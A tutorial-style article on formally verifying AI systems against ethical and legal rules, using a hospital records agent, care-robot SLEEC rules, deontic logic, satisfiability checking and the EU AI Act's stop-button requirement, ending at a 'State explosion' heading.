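# Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring for ethical and governance constraints on AI systems

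## What it means to check an AI system against a rule

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It developed through work on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, and was applied to ethical rules more recently. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues wrote that this work had only just begun, and cited two papers, from 2015 and 2016.

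The rules can be concrete. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis consider a failed unmanned aircraft whose possible crash sites are a school, a field full of animals and a road. The software agent controlling it ranks people above animals and animals above property. Fisher and Dennis verify that if the chosen site violates an ethical concern, every other available site would have violated one at least as serious. The proof does not show whether the ranking is right, which is a separate question that engineers call validation.

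Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring can show that a system follows a rule or detect when it does not. All three use the same few concepts, which are easiest to learn from an example.

### A hospital agent that sends patient records

For example, a hospital might use a software agent to send patient records to outside clinics. The hospital may share a record only with the patient's consent. A formal model (a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings) can use just two variables. *Consent* is the patient's status in the hospital's register, which is *none*, *given* or *withdrawn*. *Sending* is *idle* when the agent is doing nothing with the patient's record, *queued* when the record is waiting to be sent, and *sending* when the agent is sending it.

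A state is the values, at one moment, of everything the formal model keeps track of. Here that means one value for each variable, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. The system starts at (none, idle). From there it moves in steps, and each step changes one variable:

| Step | Possible when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient gives consent | consent is *none* or *withdrawn*, and the agent is not *sending* | consent becomes *given* |
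| The patient withdraws consent | consent is *given*, and the agent is not *sending* | consent becomes *withdrawn* |
| The agent queues the record | the agent is *idle* and consent is *given* | sending becomes *queued* |
| The agent sends the record | the agent has the record *queued*; it does not look at the register again | sending becomes *sending* |
| The agent finishes | the agent is *sending* | sending becomes *idle* |

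A trajectory is a sequence of states, or of actions and states, that the system can pass through from its start. The most ordinary trajectory is (none, idle), (given, idle), (given, queued), (given, sending), (given, idle).

Agents built on language models can be modelled in the same way. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats each step as a tool call, which is the agent's request to run an outside program with particular arguments. A transition function $\Delta: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{T} \to \mathcal{S}$ takes the current state and a tool call and returns the next state.

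The model has only nine states, far fewer than a real records system, because it leaves out the network, the file format, the clinic's opening hours and everything else that has no bearing on consent. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a care robot. Its "ethics state space" is a view of the full system state that keeps only the attributes needed to judge whether the robot complies with ethical principles.

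A constraint is a formally stated rule that every trajectory must satisfy. The simplest kind is a state constraint, which specifies states that no trajectory may enter. In the hospital example, the constraint is that the agent is never *sending* unless consent is *given*. This forbids two of the nine states, (none, sending) and (withdrawn, sending). If $B$ is the set of these two states, a trajectory $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ satisfies the constraint exactly when $s_i \notin B$ for every $i$.

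*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) distinguishes a constraint from an ordinary rule of conduct. A rule of conduct typically specifies which actions an agent can take in which context, while a constraint specifies a state that must not occur. If the system satisfies the constraint, it is mathematically certain never to reach that state. The care robot of De Sanctis and colleagues has a rule of conduct very close to the hospital's constraint. When a person asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares them unless the patient did not consent or the person lacks authorisation, in which case it refuses and explains why. The request triggers this rule, whereas the hospital's constraint applies when the data are sent, which may be much later.

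### What "on all trajectories" claims

Suppose the hospital tests its agent before deploying it. In one test, the patient consents, and the agent queues the record and sends it. In another, the patient never consents, and the agent queues nothing. In a third, the patient consents but withdraws consent while the agent is idle, and the agent sends nothing. The agent passes all three tests.

The hospital now knows that three trajectories satisfy the constraint. The model has infinitely many, because the patient can give and withdraw consent any number of times between one record and the next, so another thousand tests would still leave infinitely many untried. *Runtime Verification*, by Leucker and Stolz, defines testing as the examination of a subset of a system's behaviours. Its standard limit is that it can detect errors but cannot prove that there are none. The claim that the constraint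 holds on all trajectories is much stronger, and one violating trajectory refutes it, however odd the order of events and however many other trajectories satisfy the constraint.

We can check a state constraint even when a system has infinitely many trajectories. The hospital's constraint fails only if some trajectory reaches (none, sending) or (withdrawn, sending), so it is enough to find out which of the nine states the system can reach.

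Trying to prove that a program is safe for all inputs can reveal bugs that testing many inputs misses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on automatically generated inputs to try to crash it. OpenNET's Russian-language news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. That covers more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ different inputs, far too many to test individually. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them years old.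 None of these properties is ethical, but someone testing an AI system against a consent rule also can't try every input.

Testing still has the advantage that it can be run on the real machine in real surroundings. Charisi and colleagues expect it to remain crucial wherever physical devices are involved. They consider it less exhaustive than formal proof but able to cover many more scenarios.

### Safety and liveness

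Not every rule comes down to a list of forbidden states. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, points to earlier work by Priya and Rao in which ethical requirements also cover a system's behaviour over time. The hospital has rules of this kind as well. Two of them concern patients who withdraw consent, and "answered" here means that the hospital confirms the withdrawal to the patient:

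- Every withdrawal is eventually answered.
- Every withdrawal is answered within 72 hours.

The two rules belong to different classes, although they look like a loose and a strict version of one rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that computer scientists still use. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the execution stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all of its executions are in the set.

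A safety property is one whose every violation shows at some definite point. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the sequence $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$ outside $P$,

$$\exists i \;\; \forall \beta: \;\; \sigma_i \beta \notin P.$$

When a trajectory violates a safety property, the violation has happened by some moment $i$, and no continuation $\beta$ can repair it. The hospital's state constraint is a safety property because once the agent is sending without consent, nothing it does afterwards can make the trajectory obey the rule.

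A liveness property requires that something happen eventually, and no finite run can refute it. Formally, for every finite sequence of states $\alpha$,

$$\exists \beta: \;\; \alpha \beta \in P.$$

"Every withdrawal is eventually answered" is a liveness property. No log file, however long, contains a violation of it, because a hospital that has ignored a withdrawal for ten years may still answer it tomorrow.

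The 72-hour rule is a safety property, because if the patient has no answer when the 72 hours run out, the violation is complete at that moment. Adding the deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property. It also makes the rule stronger, since anyone who answers within 72 hours answers eventually. The example's two variables record neither answers nor time, so to express the 72-hour rule the model needs at least a clock and a marker for an unanswered withdrawal.

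Alpern and Schneider separate the two classes because they require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one uses an invariance argument, showing that some statement holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out the bad thing. To prove a liveness property, one uses a well-foundedness argument, finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of older withdrawals still waiting ahead of this one. Many rules combine the two. For example, "The agent holds the record until the clinic has identified itself, and the clinic does identify itself" prohibits release before identification and also requires that identification eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

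Their theorem covers properties that one can judge from a single execution. It does not cover the hospital's last rule, that patients who differ only in ethnicity get the same priority. Each trajectory shows only one patient's priority, so finding a violation requires comparing two trajectories. The rule is therefore a constraint on a set of trajectories, and checking it requires different methods.

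### What "sound" means

A method is sound if it never reports a constraint as satisfied when the formal model violates it. Concluding from three passed tests that a constraint is satisfied is therefore unsound, even when the conclusion is true.

Soundness alone does not make a method useful, because a program that returns "violated" for every question is sound. The method should also be complete, meaning that it recognises every constraint the model satisfies, and there should be some assurance that it finishes on systems of realistic size. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. It found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable and that also keeps its formulas true to the intended meaning and the agent useful.

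Soundness also guarantees less than it seems to. It is a property of a method, and the program that implements the method can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians use widely. Soundness also concerns the formal model, which may differ from the system that the hospital runs. Fisher and Dennis acknowledge that they verify what an autonomous system chooses given its beliefs, and not the effects of that choice on the world. If the hospital's register is out of date, a proof about the register remains correct, but the patient's record still goes to a clinic that should not have it.

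### The three procedures

The procedures differ in their inputs, outputs and timing. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check an agent's plan before it acts, 8 check during the run, and 6 check only the record afterwards. The rest don't check at a fixed time.

**Model checking** takes a formal model, normally with finitely many states, and a constraint in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program searches every state the model can reach and returns either "true" or a counterexample, which is a trajectory of the model that breaks the constraint. For the hospital agent, a counterexample would be a list of steps from (none, idle) into a forbidden state. The check happens before the system goes into operation. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed the method independently in the early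 1980s. Clarke remarks in their joint Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), that some people use model checkers just for the counterexamples.

**Theorem proving** is also done before the system operates. It describes the system as a logical formula $S$ and the constraint as a formula $R$, then tries to derive $R$ from $S$. A successful attempt produces a proof that a small program can check line by line. The number of states does not have to be finite. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the constraint may be false or the proof may just be hard to find. In 2008 people still did most of this work by hand, according to Leucker and Schallhart (2008) in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. Language models have changed that. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they suit the job unusually well, because their hallucinations do no harm when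 the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The proofs for the 123 libraries run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET.

In **runtime monitoring**, a monitor reads the trajectory so far while the system operates, checks it against the constraint, and returns a verdict. It needs no formal model of the system, so it also works on a black box. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even when a proof exists, because the running software may behave slightly differently from the model behind the proof. A monitor that can also block, replace or add actions is called an enforcer. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes an enforcer that holds each tool call, computes the state the call would lead to, and then allows or blocks it. A monitor's verdict covers only the current run so far. It can catch an answer that comes later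 than 72 hours, but it can never report a violation of the rule that every withdrawal is eventually answered, because after any finite run an answer could still come.

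## Turning ethical and legal rules into formal constraints

Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring all require constraints written in a formal language. Laws and ethical guidelines are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them first. Mistakes in translation are hard to notice later, because a proof that a system satisfies a formula doesn't show whether the formula matches the original rule.

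### From a principle to a formula

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how to turn abstract principles into rules for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. A robot can't observe a principle such as human autonomy, so a group of ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users picks a concrete proxy for it, in this case the person's assent. The group matches the proxy to something the robot can do, which is recognise spoken assent. It then writes a rule that if the robot finds the person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues think the project should stop if the rules need a capability that nobody can build.

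The hospital's consent rule can go through the same steps:

| Step | Hospital agent |
|---|---|
| Principle | Patients' privacy |
| Proxy | The patient's consent |
| Capability | The agent can read the consent register |
| Rule | The agent sends a record only while consent is in force |
| Predicates | *sending* (the agent is sending the record), *given* (the register shows consent as given) |
| Formula | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given})$ |

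A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state or action. The arrow means "if … then", and $\mathbf{G}$ is the temporal-logic operator "always". The formula means that in every state of the trajectory, if the agent is sending the record, consent is in force. This is much narrower than the principle at the top of the table. For example, it leaves out what the clinic does with the record afterwards, which is also a matter of privacy.

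Rules often contain words that are hard to formalize as true-or-false predicates because they describe matters of degree. In a standard example in this field, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot does so unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it opens them anyway. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) points out that "undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree, and proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the user scores a top at 0.4, trousers or a skirt at 0.5 and a nightgown at 0.8, and counts as dressed from 0.8 upwards. A top and a skirt together make 0.9, which is enough, while a top alone is not. For distress, the robot would combine age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature.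 The robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose the threshold that turns a score into a yes or no.

### SLEEC rules and the word "unless"

The curtain rule is a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. Such a rule has a trigger, a response and any number of "unless" clauses, each of which can replace the response with another. The format stays close to English so that lawyers and ethicists can write the rules themselves.

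"Unless" is less clear than it looks. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to imply that the curtains stay closed if the user is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence only suggests this, because a speaker can take the suggestion back without contradiction. The clause about distress does so. They define "$\varphi$ unless $\psi$" as $\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, where $\neg$ means "not", and they read "in which case $\chi$" as the further condition $\psi \rightarrow \chi$. A rule with trigger $C_0$, response $O_0$ and two "unless" clauses then becomes

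$$(C_0 \wedge \neg C_1 \rightarrow O_0) \wedge (C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \neg C_2 \rightarrow O_1) \wedge (C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge C_2 \rightarrow O_2),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

De Sanctis and colleagues use this translation for their care robot, whose rule on sharing patient data is easy to work through. Let $a$ mean that someone asks for the data, $c$ that the patient has consented, and $u$ that the person asking has authorisation. The obligations are $s$ (share the data), $n$ (do not share them) and $e$ (explain why). The rule has one "unless" clause, whose condition is that consent or authorisation is missing, or $\neg c \vee \neg u$, with $\vee$ for "or". The result is

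$$(a \wedge c \wedge u \rightarrow s) \;\wedge\; (a \wedge (\neg c \vee \neg u) \rightarrow n \wedge e).$$

If an authorised doctor asks about a patient who has not consented, the left half does not apply, and the right half requires the robot to refuse and explain.

The formula has two weaknesses that don't show in the English sentence. First, a computer treats $s$ and $n$ as unrelated symbols, so both obligations can hold at once unless an engineer adds $\neg(s \wedge n)$. De Sanctis and colleagues add a statement of this kind for opening and closing a door. Second, if nobody asks for the data, $a$ is false and both halves of the formula are true whatever the robot does, so a robot that sends out medical records nobody requested would satisfy the rule. The hospital's formula $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given})$ rules that out, but it never requires the agent to send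 a record or explain a refusal.

The order of the clauses also matters. De Sanctis and colleagues give priority to the last clause that holds, but in the formula above a later clause counts only if all earlier ones hold too. In their rule for training sessions, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If the patient finishes every repetition and is then in pain, the condition about repetitions is false, so under the formula the robot shows the next exercise. In Calinescu and colleagues' version of the language, the outermost "unless" clause whose condition holds decides the response, so the robot would alert the nurse. De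 Sanctis and colleagues intended the order as a gradual escalation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software.

### Respectful, critical and disregarding states

De Sanctis and colleagues use their rules to divide the ethics state space, the ethically relevant part of the system's states, into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule's condition holds, so nothing needs correcting. In the ethics-critical region, at least one condition holds, and the system can return to the respectful region by carrying out the obligation. The ethics-disregarding region contains unacceptable states from which the system cannot return.

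Suppose the hospital adopts the rule that if consent is *withdrawn* while the record is *queued*, the agent removes the record from the queue. The state (withdrawn, queued) is then critical, because the agent can still prevent the record from being sent. In (withdrawn, sending), the data are already being sent to the clinic and nobody can recall them, so that state belongs to the disregarding region.

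If the hospital leaves out this rule, no condition holds in (withdrawn, queued), and the state looks respectful. With no rules at all, every state would look respectful. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore assume that the rule set is complete, meaning it covers all the ethical principles that matter to the people involved. They say a system can end up in the disregarding region if its rule set is empty or incomplete, or if it fails to carry out its obligations.

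No formula can establish this kind of completeness, because it depends on what people care about. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academic experts whether any rules were missing. One added a rule for patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, and the final set has nine rules. This check is limited, because only four experts, all from computing, could miss things a rehabilitation patient might object to.

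### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic has operators for what ought to happen. $O\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is obligatory. $\varphi$ is prohibited if its negation is obligatory, $O(\neg\varphi)$, and permitted if its negation is not obligatory. If the agent sends a record without consent, the formula $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given})$ is false of that trajectory. But an obligation still exists after the agent has broken it, so the hospital can also state what it owes the patient next, such as a notification.

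Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, combine deontic and temporal logic. Their subject is software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data, for example the increased spending that can accompany a manic episode. Their central rule prohibits collecting or using a participant's data without valid consent:

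$$O\big(\neg((\textit{Collect} \vee \textit{Use}) \wedge \neg\textit{ConsentValid})\big).$$

They also require consent to be invalid at every time after a withdrawal. Taken literally, this means that a participant who withdraws can never consent again. The hospital's patients can do so, which means that an ordinary trajectory in which a patient withdraws consent and later gives it again would violate the rule. To allow this, the formula would have to make consent invalid only until the participant gives it again.

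### Ranked properties and hard constraints

A SLEEC rule needs an "unless" clause for every exception its writers foresee. *Formal Raising* avoids these clauses by ranking whole properties. Each property has a priority number and may also be hard. The system rejects any action that violates a hard property, as long as some alternative violates none. To compare two of the remaining actions, a program counts how many properties each violates at the highest priority and prefers the action with fewer violations. If the counts are equal, it repeats the comparison at the next priority level down.

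The main example is an attacker who asks where a person is:

| Action | Protection of life (priority 100) | Truthfulness (priority 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | violated | satisfied |
| Give false information | satisfied | violated |

The actions differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie. No rule permits lying to save a life. The lie still counts as a violation of truthfulness, and the program can report it as one in its explanation.

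Because the program compares violations level by level, one violation at a high level outweighs any number at lower levels. The numbers only give an order, so 100 does not mean twice as important as 50. The example ranking puts serious harm at 90 and privacy at 40, so a hospital agent using it would send a record without consent if it predicted that withholding the record would cause serious harm. The hospital's original constraint forbids this, so the hospital would have to make consent a hard property to keep that constraint. The scheme also cannot represent a small risk. Whatever predicts the consequences must judge whether or not an action endangers life before the comparison begins.

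If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports a tie. *Formal Raising* recommends resolving ties by asking a person or adding a property, since an arbitrary choice would wrongly suggest that the ranking favors one action.

### Finding conflicts and gaps with a solver

Rules from several authors may contradict each other or leave something out. A satisfiability solver can find many of these faults. It takes a set of formulas and looks for a case in which all of them are true, and either returns such a case or reports that none exists. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, turn four kinds of fault into questions for a solver:

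| Fault | Question | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: a rule can never apply without breaking some rule | Can all the rules hold when this rule's trigger occurs? | No |
| Redundancy: the other rules already imply this one | Can the other rules hold while this one is broken? | No |
| Over-restriction: the rules block something the system is for | Can all the rules hold while the system does it? | No |
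| Gap: the rules allow a harm | Can all the rules hold while the harm occurs? | Yes |

Conflicts that arise only in particular situations are harder to find, because the solver must search for a situation in which every possible continuation breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from the home-care robot. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to make a call for four minutes if a person on the floor does not assent to one. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the call is due by minute three but forbidden until minute four, so the robot must break one of the rules. Feng and colleagues detect such conflicts by checking whether the periods in which an action is forbidden cover the whole period in which it is required. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves time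 for the call.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on 233 rules for nine systems, including a forest-protection agent and a robot that helps people dress. Some of the paper's co-authors, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, had written the rules and reviewed them by hand, while a separate group of co-authors had developed the method. The solver took less than a minute per system and found no vacuous conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction, 20 conflicts in particular situations and 38 gaps, with at least one gap in every rule set. It also reported six other gaps that the rule writers dismissed as false alarms because the description of the harm was too general.

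So missing rules were the most common fault, even after careful review. A solver can find a missing rule only if somebody has described the harm that the rule would prevent. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before checking for missing ones. If the rules contradict each other in some situation, no behaviour can satisfy them all, so the solver finds no permitted behaviour there and misses any harm that could arise in it.

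A solver can also show that rules are consistent by finding a case in which none of them applies. Adedeji and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check whether all their rules could hold together. It returned a case in which the system collected and used no data, no participant withdrew, and the oversight agent supervised nothing. The rules held vacuously, because each begins with a condition, such as "if the system collects data", that was never met. A hospital agent that never sends anything satisfies the consent rule in the same way.

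Adedeji and colleagues therefore added a test in which data collection does take place and every ethical requirement is met, and Z3 confirmed that the rules allow it. They also described a violation of each rule, such as using data without valid consent, and Z3 found each one impossible. This second result was inevitable because the researchers had given Z3 the rules as assumptions, so any case that broke a rule would be a contradiction. The tests confirm that the formulas exclude the intended violations, but they provide no evidence about how a real system behaves.

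### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Among other things, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

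If the hospital's agent counted as high-risk, its engineers might begin with

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{stop} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{halted}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". This is a liveness property, so an agent that keeps running for a week after someone presses the button has not yet violated it. The engineers need a deadline, and Article 14 gives none. If they choose five seconds and add the safe state, they get

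$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{stop} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\leq 5}(\textit{halted} \wedge \textit{safe})).$$

The agent could still halt and then start again by itself. To prevent that, the engineers can add $\mathbf{G}(\textit{halted} \rightarrow (\textit{halted} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{restart}))$, where *restart* is a human action. $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does.

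An agent without any stop button satisfies all of these formulas, because nobody ever presses it. The Act requires that a person *can* interrupt the system, and that is a statement about what is possible in each state. Branching-time logic, a kind of temporal logic that covers alternative futures, can express it:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\textit{running} \rightarrow \mathbf{EX}\,\textit{stop}).$$

In every reachable state where the agent is running, there is a possible next step in which someone presses stop. A single trajectory is not enough to judge this, because the button may work even if nobody presses it in that trajectory.

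Other words are harder to formalise. If the agent halts in the middle of a transfer, the clinic may be left with half a record, perhaps without the patient's allergies, so it is unclear whether halting at once is "safe". "Effectively" has no obvious predicate, and neither does the Act's qualification that the measures be "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. That depends on the overseers' training and state of mind, which the formal model of the agent does not include.

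Adedeji and colleagues link their consent and fairness rules to Article 10 of the Act, which covers data governance, and conclude that the Act's high-level duties can be turned into machine-checkable constraints. This is plausible for some duties, but their translation of the article into formulas is their own legal interpretation, which Z3 cannot check.

### Translation by language models

Writing such formulas by hand is slow, but language models can do much of it. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) translate company manuals, such as the rules for booking business trips, into temporal logic. One language model writes the formulas, while another works independently from the manual to generate example runs and label each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the formulas' results and returns any disagreement to the translator, which can revise the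 formula or contest the label. A third language model coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues state that final agreement does not prove the translation correct, because both models may misinterpret the manual in the same way or produce no example that shows the mistake.

One of their formulas shows how easily this can happen. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, and they write this as $\neg\textit{booked} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{checked}$: no booking until the check. The same pattern seems to suit the hospital, since "no sending until the patient consents" becomes

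$$\neg\textit{sending} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{given}.$$

But this formula stops restricting the agent after the patient first consents. It remains true even if the patient then withdraws consent and the agent sends the record anyway. Unlike a completed distance check, consent can stop being valid, so the hospital needs $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given})$. Leaving out the $\mathbf{G}$ is an equally easy mistake and a worse one, because the formula then constrains only the first state, in which the agent is *idle*.

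Anand and colleagues cite Czepa and colleagues (2019) and Greenman and colleagues (2023) for the finding that even experts struggle to formalise requirements. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training have difficulty interpreting the counterexamples a solver produces. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) shortened the solver's reports by removing irrelevant values. For one conflict, only 3 of the 15 values in the old report had helped anyone understand it. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version, partly because it also offered autocompletion.

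*MENTOR* measures the agents that follow the translated rules, so it gives only indirect evidence about the translation. With rules translated by Claude Opus 5, an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini completed 40% of a set of retail tasks correctly in all five attempts, compared with 21% without the rules. The failures on the other 60% may come from the translation, the language model that interprets the tools' output, or the agent, so that figure is not an error rate for the formulas. Compliance fell when Anand and colleagues used weaker models for the translation, which suggests that translation errors affect the result but does not show how common they are.

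### Does formalising ethics hide the value choices?

A common objection to formalising ethical and legal rules is that it makes moral decisions look like engineering. Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that justice has too many sides to fit into a single mathematical objective. For example, a society allocating educational opportunities must decide whether to consider only grades or also poverty and regional inequality. Ahn considers this choice a judgement about justice, even if it appears in the software as a technical setting. Giving privacy a priority of 40 is also a judgement of this kind.

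*Formal Raising* acknowledges that its ranking is a choice, but argues that writing it down makes that choice visible. Two institutions can run the same program with different priorities and reach different decisions, and anyone who compares their priority tables can see why. If the same preference exists only in a language model's training data, nobody can look it up. The paper does not claim that formalisation settles disagreements about priorities.

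The interviews by De Sanctis and colleagues partly support this reply. The researchers had noted beside each rule which principles it serves, and had linked the refusal to share data without consent to autonomy. One expert objected that the refusal merely follows a legal requirement, while two others thought it protects autonomy. The researchers sided with the first. The disagreement came to light because they had written the principles down. Reading the formula alone would not have revealed it, because the formula is the same on either view.

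Formalising therefore exposes some choices more than others, depending on where they were made. A critic who thinks privacy should rank above 40 can point to the line and propose another number. Finding out what counts as "dressed" or "adequately informed" takes more work, because those decisions are in the predicate definitions, which may be long and technical. If nobody thought of a patient's concern when writing the rules, the specification contains nothing about it.

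## Model checking: searching every state of a formal model

Once a rule is written as a formula, people only have to supply a formal model of the system. A program called a model checker then automatically searches the model's states to check whether the rule holds. The main difficulty is that realistic models often have far too many states to search.

### Searching for a forbidden state

A state constraint holds if the system can't reach any forbidden state, so the model checker works out which states it can reach:

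1. Enter the start state in a record of known states and on a to-do list.
2. Take the oldest state off the to-do list. If it is forbidden, stop and report a violation.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one step can lead to. Enter each new state in the record and on the to-do list, and note which state it came from.
4. Go back to step 2. If the to-do list is empty, report that the constraint is satisfied.

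The search always ends, because each state goes on the to-do list at most once. It can't miss a reachable state, because whenever it examines a state, it adds all the states one step further on. It takes the oldest state on the list first, so it moves outwards from the start, and the first violation it finds is one of those that take the fewest steps to reach.

For the hospital agent, the search finds these states:

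| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (none, idle) |
| 1 | (given, idle) |
| 2 | (withdrawn, idle), (given, queued) |
| 3 | (withdrawn, queued), (given, sending) |
| 4 | (withdrawn, sending) |

The search has reached 7 of the 9 states. The other two, (none, queued) and (none, sending), are unreachable because the agent queues a record only with consent and no step ever sets consent back to *none*. One of the reached states, (withdrawn, sending), is forbidden, so the agent violates the constraint. Following the notes back to the start gives the counterexample: the patient gives consent, the agent queues the record, the patient withdraws consent, and the agent sends the record. The hospital's three tests missed this because none of them had the patient withdraw consent while a record was queued.

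The agent checks the register when it queues a record but not when it sends the record. Suppose the engineers add a second check, so that the agent sends a queued record only if consent is *given*. The search now reaches 6 states, none of them forbidden, and the constraint holds on all trajectories of the model.

This proof relies on the model's assumption that a patient can't withdraw consent while the agent is sending. If the engineers allowed withdrawal during sending, (withdrawn, sending) would again be four steps from the start, and no check before sending could prevent it. The hospital would have to decide whether consent is required throughout the transfer or only when it begins.

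### Checking formulas about whole trajectories

An agent that never sends anything also satisfies the consent rule, so the hospital might add that every queued record is eventually sent:

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{queued} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{sending}).$$

This is a liveness property, which no single state can violate, so searching for forbidden states won't find a violation. In a finite model, though, every infinite trajectory must revisit some state. If any trajectory violates the formula, at least one does so by repeating a loop forever, and a model checker can search for such a loop.

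To do this, it builds an automaton, a small machine that reads a trajectory one state at a time and accepts exactly those that violate the formula. The negation of the formula is $\mathbf{F}(\textit{queued} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{sending})$, which means that at some point a record is queued and the agent never sends anything from then on. The automaton for it has two positions:

- ***Before*** is the starting position. The automaton can stay here whatever it reads, and when it reads a state with a queued record it may move to *stuck*.
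- ***Stuck*** is where the automaton stays as long as the agent isn't sending. If the agent sends, this attempt fails.

The automaton accepts a trajectory if some choice of moves takes it through *stuck* infinitely often. Computer scientists call this a Büchi automaton.

The model checker then runs the system and the automaton together. Each combined state is a pair, such as (given, queued) with *before*. The corrected agent has 6 reachable states, and each can occur with *before*. Only (given, queued) and (withdrawn, queued) can occur with *stuck*, which makes 8 reachable pairs. The two *stuck* pairs form a loop, because the patient can repeatedly withdraw consent and give it again. That loop is a counterexample in which the record stays in the queue forever. If no reachable loop passed through *stuck*, the formula would hold on all trajectories.

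If the hospital does not regard this as a fault in the agent, its engineers can add a fairness assumption, which here means that if the agent gets infinitely many opportunities to send a record, it eventually takes one. In the loop, the agent gets an opportunity every time the patient renews consent, so the assumption excludes the loop and the formula holds. The proof then covers only systems in which the assumption is true.

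Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that checking formulas of linear temporal logic, the kind used here, is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem is as hard as any other with this property, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The usual method takes time proportional to the number of model states multiplied by the number of automaton positions, and a formula of length $n$ may need about $2^n$ positions.

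In practice, the number of states causes more trouble than the length of the formula, which rarely stops a check because most rules are short. Engineers describe a model by its variables, and each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. Even deciding whether the model can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete in the length of this description.

### State explosion

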